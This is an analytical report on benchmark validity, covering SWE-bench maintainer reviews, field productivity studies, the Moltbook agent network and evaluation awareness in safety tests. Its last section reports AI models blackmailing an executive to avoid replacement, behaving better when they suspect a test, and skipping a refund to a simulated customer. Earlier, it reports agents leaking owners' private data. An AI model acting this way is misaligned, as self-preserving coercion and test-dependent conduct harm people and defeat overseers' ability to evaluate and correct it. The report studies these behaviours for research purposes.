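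The low rate for human patches shows how much maintainers can disagree with each other, or with their project's earlier decisions. But they rated about 85 per cent of the human patches at least 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements must have been about finishing touches. When METR applied this looser standard to the AI patches, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

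Dividing by 0.68 makes an assumption about errors. Let t be the true share of acceptable patches, a the chance that a maintainer accepts a good one, and f the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. Then

observed acceptance = a × t + f × (1 − t)

and therefore

t = (observed acceptance − f) / (a − f)

METR's adjustment is correct if f is zero and a is 0.68. If maintainers also accept 10 per cent of bad patches (an invented figure), the true share of good patches for the model with 34 per cent acceptance is 0.24 / 0.58, or 41 per cent, instead of 50. The adjustment could also underestimate the models, because 0.68 is too high if the maintainers recognised some human patches and accepted them for that reason.

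METR sorted the rejections into three main groups: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the bug properly. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected more of its patches for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

These differences can affect which model looks best. METR measured the length of a task by how long it takes a human, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds in 50% of attempts.

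| Model | By the automatic tests | By maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but joint last on the maintainers' decisions. The individual figures are uncertain, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. But they suggest that the tests can mislead people comparing models as well as people looking for an absolute success rate.

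It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the SWE-bench score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the best models of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to show a trend. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

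The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed for pytest, so METR can't tell whether the project has high standards or just that maintainer does.

### A review without a conversation

Human developers usually get to revise their patches in response to feedback. In METR's study, the maintainers could write comments but no agent would act on them, so a patch that needed one small correction, such as a different function name, counted as a rejection. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying the maintainers, and expects that better instructions could remove many of the faults.

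The maintainers also lacked continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on each pull request, because METR couldn't keep these running on old versions of the code. It told them instead that the patches had passed an automatic grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The review was itself simulated, so accepted patches went no further than a private copy and the maintainers would never have to look after the code.

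Live projects provide a check, although on different patches. According to *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), projects merged 57 per cent of agents' pull requests for making software faster and 65 per cent of human ones, a much smaller difference than METR's results might suggest. But among merged requests, the median time to merge was 0.03 hours (under two minutes) for agents and 2.65 hours for humans. Two minutes is hardly enough for a careful review, so in many cases the person who ran the agent had probably already approved the change.

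Merging is also an imperfect measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and projects had merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests the researchers could check, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code, so those tests couldn't have shown that the fix worked. Maintainers can judge whether code suits their project, but they may accept a claim about speed without measuring it. In customer service, too, the automatic reward and the customer's opinion often disagree, and either can be wrong.

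### Faulty tests are a separate problem

Some of the difference between passing tests and being mergeable comes from bad tests, which benchmark designers can repair without asking a maintainer anything.

| Problem | Effect on the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A test demands a detail that the bug report never mentions | Too low | Rewrite the test |
| The tests miss an input that the patch handles wrongly | Too high | Add tests |
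| The model has already seen the real fix | Too high | Use new or private tasks |
| Nobody judges style, documentation or upkeep | Too high | Ask maintainers, or write their standards into the grading |

Only the last row describes the loss of an institution. METR's maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the bug, and better tests might have caught those. The 24-point gap therefore reflects both the lack of human judgment and the weaknesses of the tests.

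OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 27.6 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, which understates agents' ability. These make up 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks were flawed. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, which overstates their ability.

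OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. In July 2026 it reported that roughly 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, based on an audit. Leading models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed unstated requirements, benefited from lax tests or known the answers. The Decoder reports that another organisation had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from projects' histories. A frozen repository is a fair test only if the agent can't find the project's later fix.

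Better tests are hard to write. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 60 Django patches that passed the official tests but failed a stricter set, and found that eight were correct. Seven of these had failed because the stricter tests required details, such as a particular helper name or message, that the bug report didn't specify. Of another 30 patches that passed both sets, three were wrong.

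The company Cognition has tried to build maintainers' judgment into a benchmark, FrontierCode. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects, and that each task took 40 hours of work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each patch is scored on a weighted list of criteria, and failing any essential one reduces the score to zero. The benchmark therefore includes standards that SWE-bench leaves out, but not the exchange between author and reviewer. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so independent maintainers should check the benchmark's grades.

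### Whether agents save developers time

A patch that nobody would merge can still be a useful draft. In its 2025 comparison, METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make a test-passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers took. METR calls this estimate very rough, and it excludes the time a developer would spend instructing the agent. If it is roughly right, a patch that counts as a failure could save a developer most of an hour.

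METR's randomised trial of experienced open-source developers, which ran from February to June 2025, found no such saving. Developers listed tasks they wanted to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent). Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers believed AI had made them faster. The projects were mostly large and old, with strict standards, and the tools now seem primitive.

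METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took the returning developers 18 per cent less time (the interval runs from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new ones 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). But METR considers these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while the agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

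The missing tasks were probably those where AI would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a time saving of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks the true effect is larger than its estimates and is changing the study's design. Sandboxes avoid this problem because researchers can run the same task with and without a tool as often as they like, whereas live studies need people who are willing to work without it.

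### More code for the same reviewers

Faster coding at a company also creates work for colleagues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

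To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer before and after starting to use the tools, relative to co-workers in the same month. Their main estimate is an increase of 46 per cent. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company also had newer code and unlimited AI budgets, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12 per cent and not statistically significant, which fits METR's first trial better.

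The total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. As a result, the review process changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is mildly reassuring, but the measure would miss unnoticed bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. METR used maintainers' judgment as a fixed standard for AI patches. At this company, AI patches changed how much judgment people applied, and so changed what a merge meant. A benchmark with maintainers' standards built in would miss this change because it applies them the same way every time, whereas human reviewers get tired and fall behind.

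Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured software releases and app use as well as the amount of code written. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. With all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180 per cent more commits (recorded sets of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not.

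Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks in human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with a single stage shows the effect. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, with equal weights (an invented choice). Output is then

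Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. If the amount of code rises by 180 per cent and human effort stays the same, Y is 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise Y to only 1.26.

### What a field result measures

These field results measure something different from a SWE-bench score. SWE-bench counts how many preselected tasks an agent completes alone. In the field, developers choose which tasks to give the agent, correct its work and discard some of it, and researchers compare the time or output with what people manage without AI. A mediocre agent could save time if its user gives it only the tasks it does well, and a much better one might add little to a company's releases if its patches wait in a review queue.

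Amounts of code are especially hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues dispute this. His estimate assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. If agents now write two lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in what the code does.

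## Moltbook: a live network of agents in which humans took part unseen

In the field studies of coding agents, researchers knew at least roughly who was using AI and when. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, researchers could read millions of posts but couldn't see which ones a person had requested or written. The agents had real owners, which no replica has, but researchers couldn't see most of what those owners did.

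### How an agent came to post

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, intended for only agents to post and for people to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps a language model working in the background on the owner's computer. Owners add an agent by registering it and confirming ownership with a post on X.

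People influence what such an agent writes in several ways. The owner can tell it what to post. The owner can also edit the text files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, which is why *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens Moltbook's agents to programmable personas. The agent also picks up context from its owner's chats, documents and errands. Moltbook's operators supply a checklist, which the agent downloads at regular intervals and works through in a routine called the heartbeat. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes the steps as checking the feed, perhaps commenting, perhaps posting, and moving on.

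Early observers mostly saw machines talking among themselves. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* reported more than 152,000 agents within days of Moltbook's opening. One agent complained that humans were taking screenshots of its conversations, and another published a manifesto for a "total purge" of humanity. Others proposed an agent-only language and a religion called Crustafarianism. Baxter, in *There’s a new ‘Reddit for AIs’, with no humans allowed*, explained that people couldn't take part directly because posting required code.

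### About 17,000 owners

The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site's database was open to anyone and listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a short program, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending a simple web request. Outsiders could also change the database, so the record of old posts wasn't secure either. Fortune (2026) quotes the conclusion of Wiz's Gal Nagli that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

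The ratio of 88 to 1 is easy to misread, though, because most registered agents never posted. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only 20,894 agents with at least one post on 2 February, when the site displayed a total of about 1.6 million. In the data behind *MoltGraph* (2026), one X account was linked to 2,328 agents, but no other account was linked to more than four. So a typical agent that posted probably didn't belong to a large fleet.

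Later in February, Moltbook added a puzzle that a language model can solve much faster than a person. The puzzle doesn't keep people out either, because a person can have a model solve it and then post whatever they like.

### Sorting accounts by the timing of their posts

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes an attempt to separate agents that followed the heartbeat from agents that people were prompting. The idea is that a scheduled program posts at even intervals, while a person prompts it whenever he has time. The method has four steps:

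1. Take every author with at least five posts. Ignore comments, which agents may write at irregular times in reaction to others.
2. List the gaps between consecutive posts, leaving out any shorter than a second.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean to get the coefficient of variation (CoV).
4. Class the author as autonomous if the CoV is below 0.5, human-influenced if it is above 1, and mixed if it is in between.

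For example, an agent with gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours has a CoV of 0.09. If a person prompts an agent four times in one evening and once the next day, with gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 23 hours, the agent's CoV is 1.6.

The data covered 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first fourteen days.

| Class | Authors | Share of classified authors | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
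| Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The label "human-influenced" is the weak point, because an agent working alone can also post at irregular intervals if it doesn't post every time it wakes. An agent that checks Moltbook at exactly equal intervals and posts each time with probability p has a CoV of √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks. An agent that posts at half of its checks has a CoV of 0.71 and counts as mixed, although nobody is prompting it.

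Interruptions can push an agent's CoV above 1. Moltbook went offline for a reported 44 hours in the middle of the fourteen days, and the description of the method mentions no correction for this. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for ten days, with the shutdown in between. It would have 60 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, giving a CoV of 1.09, so the method would classify this regular agent as human-influenced. An owner closing a laptop for the weekend would have much the same effect. On 5 February the operators also changed the heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes, which would make an agent that followed it look erratic.

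The study's own figures fit this explanation. In two shorter windows after the restart, the autonomous share was 47.9 and 39.3 per cent instead of 15.3. (Agents also tend to look steadier over a few days than over two weeks, so the shutdown may explain only part of the difference.)

Irregular timing can even be a sign of automation. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the busiest accounts and found irregular timing in 99 of them. The busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is too fast for a person. Their figures include comments as well as posts, so they aren't directly comparable with figures for posts alone, but some programs on Moltbook clearly work in bursts.

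The method's error rates are unknown because it was not tested on accounts whose operators were known. The correction used for METR's maintainers, which allowed for both kinds of wrong decision, shows how much these rates affect the estimate. If 90 per cent of human-run accounts and 10 per cent of autonomous ones have irregular timing, the true share of human-run accounts is (0.548 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 56 per cent. If half of the autonomous accounts have irregular timing instead, the share is (0.548 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 12 per cent. Both pairs of rates are invented, but the data don't rule out either.

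### What the shutdown can prove

*The Moltbook Illusion* uses the shutdown that followed the security breach as the main check on its method. The operators reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. If timing separates two kinds of account, the two should have come back at different rates. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which the paper presents as confirmation.

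This is weak support because heartbeat agents and prompted agents both needed new keys, so both had to wait for their owners. The paper is also inconsistent about the result, with the human-influenced agents returning first in one passage and the heartbeat agents returning first in another.

The shutdown dates are also doubtful. The stated start and end, on 31 January and 3 February, are about 68 hours apart, not 44. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data also show a spike of activity around 1 and 2 February, when Moltbook was supposedly offline. The author acknowledges working under extreme time pressure and using AI tools heavily, and warns that errors may remain.

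### Which striking episodes came from agents

*The Moltbook Illusion* also traces six much-discussed themes to the first post that contained certain keywords.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in its share of posts after the restart | The author's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
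| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's instructions |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent, but the method could classify only four of the first authors. Only 15.3 per cent of all classified authors count as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous authors about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

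The declines after the restart aren't conclusive either. Talk of "my human" dropped almost fourfold, even though the author attributes that theme to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A joke religion might also lose its appeal within a week without anyone withdrawing support. Nobody has traced any of these episodes to an agent acting alone, but the timing evidence doesn't prove that people wrote them.

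The better candidates for unprompted behaviour are less dramatic. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) presents three agents whose machine-like traces, in her view, rule out a human controlling them. She also found agents adapting a practice from Islamic hadith scholarship, which records who passed on each saying, to vet software add-ons and authenticate memories. Such traces show only that nobody typed the posts, and an owner could still have mentioned hadith in a file or a chat.

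Luo and colleagues' main result suggests that such influence is common. They matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared 43 features of topics, values, emotion and style. The agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owner had left the agent's public description blank. An agent whose owner uses it to track coin prices may therefore post about cryptocurrency without being asked to. Such posts are hard to classify as either "human" or "autonomous".

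### Closed societies of agents

In a closed society, researchers write every input themselves. In a well-known early example, Generative Agents (2023), Park and colleagues put 25 characters played by a language model in a small simulated town. They gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters spread the invitation among themselves, and several turned up at the right time. Crustafarianism may also have come from people, but here the researchers knew where the idea came from because they had planted it. AgentSociety, a 2025 simulation, used the approach with more than 10,000 agents to study subjects such as political polarisation and the effects of a hurricane.

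Such a population usually runs on one model or a few, so if 10,000 characters agree, they may have reached agreement or may all have started with the same habit. The owners of Moltbook's agents could choose any model, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found a uniform vocabulary and a flattering tone across its communities.

Simulated characters also have no real owners whose information they could reveal. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6 per cent of Moltbook's agents revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, in some cases about health or money. To study such leaks in a closed simulation, researchers would have to invent the information and decide how much of it each agent had seen.

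### Norms, influence and collective behaviour

| Question | Closed society | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Can agents develop a norm that nobody gave them? | Yes, researchers can check every instruction | Hard to tell, because owners' files are private |
| Does one message change what others do? | Remove the message and run the society again | Mostly correlations |
| What happens when thousands of people release their agents? | Only as well as researchers can simulate the owners | Observable, but mixed with spam and human posts |

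Findings on norms already conflict. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents and reports that they converged on their communities' norms and enforced them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement, and 92.5 per cent of the communities they analysed covered nearly every topic in similar proportions. The two teams may have measured different things. Even if agents did enforce a norm, their owners or Moltbook's operators might have told them to.

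Influence is just as hard to measure on a live site. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that human influence on a conversation halves every 0.58 replies. The estimate is based on message length, which fell from 119 words in the opening post to 16 two replies down. Replies tend to be shorter than posts anyway, so the figure is weak evidence of whether anyone's ideas carried through the conversation.

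Moltbook's operators produced better evidence when they changed the instructions for every agent at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of the instruction files and compared behaviour before and after six changes. When the operators limited new agents' activity on 8 February, average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, the operators told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 per cent.

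Every agent got the new instructions at the same time, so there was no control group, and growth or spam could have contributed to the changes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow explicit steps and ignore vague advice. But the March checklist also made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, and the share of threads in which the original poster took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. The researchers had only four days of data after that change, so the effect may have come later.

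*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) finds many of the statistical patterns of human forums among about 185,000 active agents across the whole network. For example, a few accounts and posts get most of the activity. Spam can produce the same pattern. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of the comments up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

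*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) nevertheless describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful and limits its conclusions to the text, because the study hadn't checked that every account was non-human.

It is not yet known whether any finding about norms or influence holds both on Moltbook and in a closed society. Zerhoudi and colleagues contrast the friendships and joint plans in Generative Agents with Moltbook, where 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads. But Park and colleagues designed the Generative Agents town to encourage social behaviour, while Moltbook's agents were mostly working through a checklist, so the difference could come from the instructions rather than the live setting.

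A private copy of Moltbook could test this. Researchers could give half of its OpenClaw agents the old checklist and the other half the new one, which would supply the missing control group. They could also have volunteers secretly prompt some of the agents, to measure how often the timing method misclassifies an account. Those error rates would help correct the live figures, provided the volunteers behaved roughly like the real owners of agents on Moltbook, whose habits are largely unknown.

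## Safety tests: when a model judges whether its environment is real

In a safety test, an agent can't be sure whether the people it deals with exist, and its guess may change how it behaves. A replica can therefore mislead researchers even if every rule in it is correct. Similarly, people who know that a fire alarm is a drill may leave more slowly than they would in a real fire, even though the stairs and exits are the same.

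Suppose a model takes its environment for a test in a share b of its runs. It misbehaves at rate m(test) in those runs and at rate m(real) in the others, so its overall rate is

rate = b × m(test) + (1 − b) × m(real)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of replica runs and 5 per cent of live ones, it will misbehave in 1.9 per cent of replica runs and about 9.6 per cent of live ones, although only its suspicion differs. A replica can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is at stake. In Vending-Bench, a model skipped a refund for this reason, because the customer was simulated.

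*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recommends distinguishing between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still behave as it otherwise would.

### The blackmail study of June 2025

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* put 16 models in charge of the email at a fictional company. The model reads that an executive called Kyle plans to replace it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. The researchers deliberately closed off the harmless options. For example, the emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board is out of reach. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail Kyle in 96 per cent of runs when it faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and in 86 per cent when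 it faced only replacement. No model blackmailed him when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflicting goal.

The researchers then added a notice to the version with the threat of replacement, telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should consider which before doing anything else. They ran this setup 500 times.

| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Runs | Blackmail rate |
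|---|---|---|
| The scenario was real | 107 (21.4%) | 55.1% |
| It was in an evaluation | 324 (64.8%) | 6.5% |
| Neither | 69 (13.8%) | – |

The model blackmailed eight times as often in runs where it believed the scenario was real, but that belief may not have caused the difference. The researchers didn't decide which runs would contain which belief, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

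Suppose a model reasons carefully in 80 of 100 runs and hastily in 20, and its belief about whether the scenario is real has no effect on whether it blackmails. In the careful runs, it says the scenario is a test 95 per cent of the time and blackmails 5 per cent of the time. In the hasty runs, it says the scenario is real 80 per cent of the time and blackmails 75 per cent of the time. Across both groups, it says the scenario is real in 20 runs and blackmails in 61 per cent of them. It blackmails in 8.5 per cent of the other 80. These invented figures produce roughly the gap that Anthropic found, but in this example telling the model what to believe would not close it.

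Leaning towards blackmail could also make a model more likely to call the scenario real, rather than the other way round. Anthropic itself warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

The researchers did control whether Claude got the notice. Even if all 69 undecided runs ended in blackmail, the overall rate with the notice was at most 30 per cent, far below the 86 or 96 per cent without it. So raising the question seems to have changed Claude's behaviour a great deal, whatever the effect of its answer. Raising it may also create suspicion that wasn't there before. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* looked at open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in agentic misalignment scenarios and found that most hardly ever mentioned being tested. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the awareness even in capable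 models.

### Experiments that changed the belief

Telling a model that it is being tested is the simplest way to change what it believes about its environment. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports an experiment that gave four models the same requests in six languages and varied only a short note at the start. A note announcing a scored safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points compared with no note. A note saying that responses were logged for service quality raised them by only 2.5 points, so being monitored explains little of the effect. The evaluation note also raised refusals of harmless requests by 3.9 points, which suggests that the models became somewhat more cautious about everything.

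The requests were the same in every condition, so this is much better causal evidence than the blackmail figures. But the researchers controlled what the models were told, which may differ from what they believed. A model might disbelieve the note, or treat the words "safety evaluation" as a hint to be careful without forming any view about whether its environment is real.

Steering acts on the model's internal state instead. Researchers feed it pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The average difference gives a direction v. While the model is answering, they change its activations h to

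h′ = h + λv

where a positive λ pushes the model towards treating the prompt as a test and a negative one pushes it away. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) applied this kind of steering to three reasoning models, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* counts such experiments as causal evidence that test awareness affects safety-related behaviour.

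*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed an internal feature of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, which is consistent with the idea that it had been behaving well partly because it suspected a test. However, the feature might also help the model notice scams or manipulative requests, and weakening that ability could also worsen its behaviour.

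A model's statements turn out to be a poor guide to its internal state. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a direction in the internal activations of each of six open-weight models that separated test prompts from real chats. When used to rank one prompt of each kind, it was right more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers would show it (the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19). However, steering the models along the same direction made them talk about tests more often.

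Internal measures of evaluation awareness may not capture a belief that the model is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such measures mostly respond to the structured format of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. A model can detect that a prompt looks like an exam question without inferring anything about who is asking.

The effect also depends on what kind of test the model infers it is in. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B's rate of compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. The motive may be sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, rather than concealment. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering a model towards sycophancy raised its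 test awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming.

I'd put it no more strongly than this: belief changes some behaviours in some models.

 The experiments don't establish how much of the gap in Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates came from what it believed.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, which runs such tests for developers, cited this awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. Heidari and colleagues appear to describe the same case, reporting that the evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

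Forkast reports that in Apollo's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment evaluation in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may detect tests less often, or it may just mention them less often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it recognised a test, with no sign of this in its written reasoning. The share of runs in which a model mentions a test is therefore best read as a minimum for the share in which it detects one.

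Anthropic's researchers chose the main case studies for a 2026 audit from runs in which the model didn't mention an evaluation. Anthropic concedes that this falls far short of ruling out subtler awareness. Selecting runs this way could also make them unrepresentative, for the same reason that the two groups in the blackmail study weren't comparable.

### Tests built from real conversations

If artificial prompts give a test away, developers can use real ones. OpenAI's system cards include benchmarks made from ChatGPT prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Each prompt is realistic, but the collection overrepresents difficult cases, and OpenAI cautions in *GPT-5.4 Thinking* that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues instead samples ordinary conversations evenly. The new model writes replies, another model grades them, and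 the same grader checks real traffic after release.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who allow their conversations to be used this way, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. They also measured whether GPT-5.2 could distinguish the simulation from real use.

| GPT-5.2's runs (%) | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests | SWE-bench |
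|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38 | 5.12 | 99.99 | 100.00 |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 26.80 | 0.000 |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12 | 0.076 | 61.87 | 29.06 |

By these measures, the simulation was about as convincing as real use. The model identified the traditional tests mostly from obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The few real conversations it mistook for tests were largely from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

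OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages would be about 15 or 7. When a behaviour's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while the benchmarks of difficult prompts did so in 7. But Williams and colleagues found it hard to beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average.

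The method's largest gap is in measuring rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one case. The blackmail study gave the model a secret about an executive and the news that he was about to replace it. ChatGPT users rarely provide both, so a representative sample will hardly ever contain that situation. Researchers can either invent it, which risks making the model suspicious, or wait for users to produce it.

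Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each step depends on what their tools return. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the figure was 11.6 per cent. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might do better.

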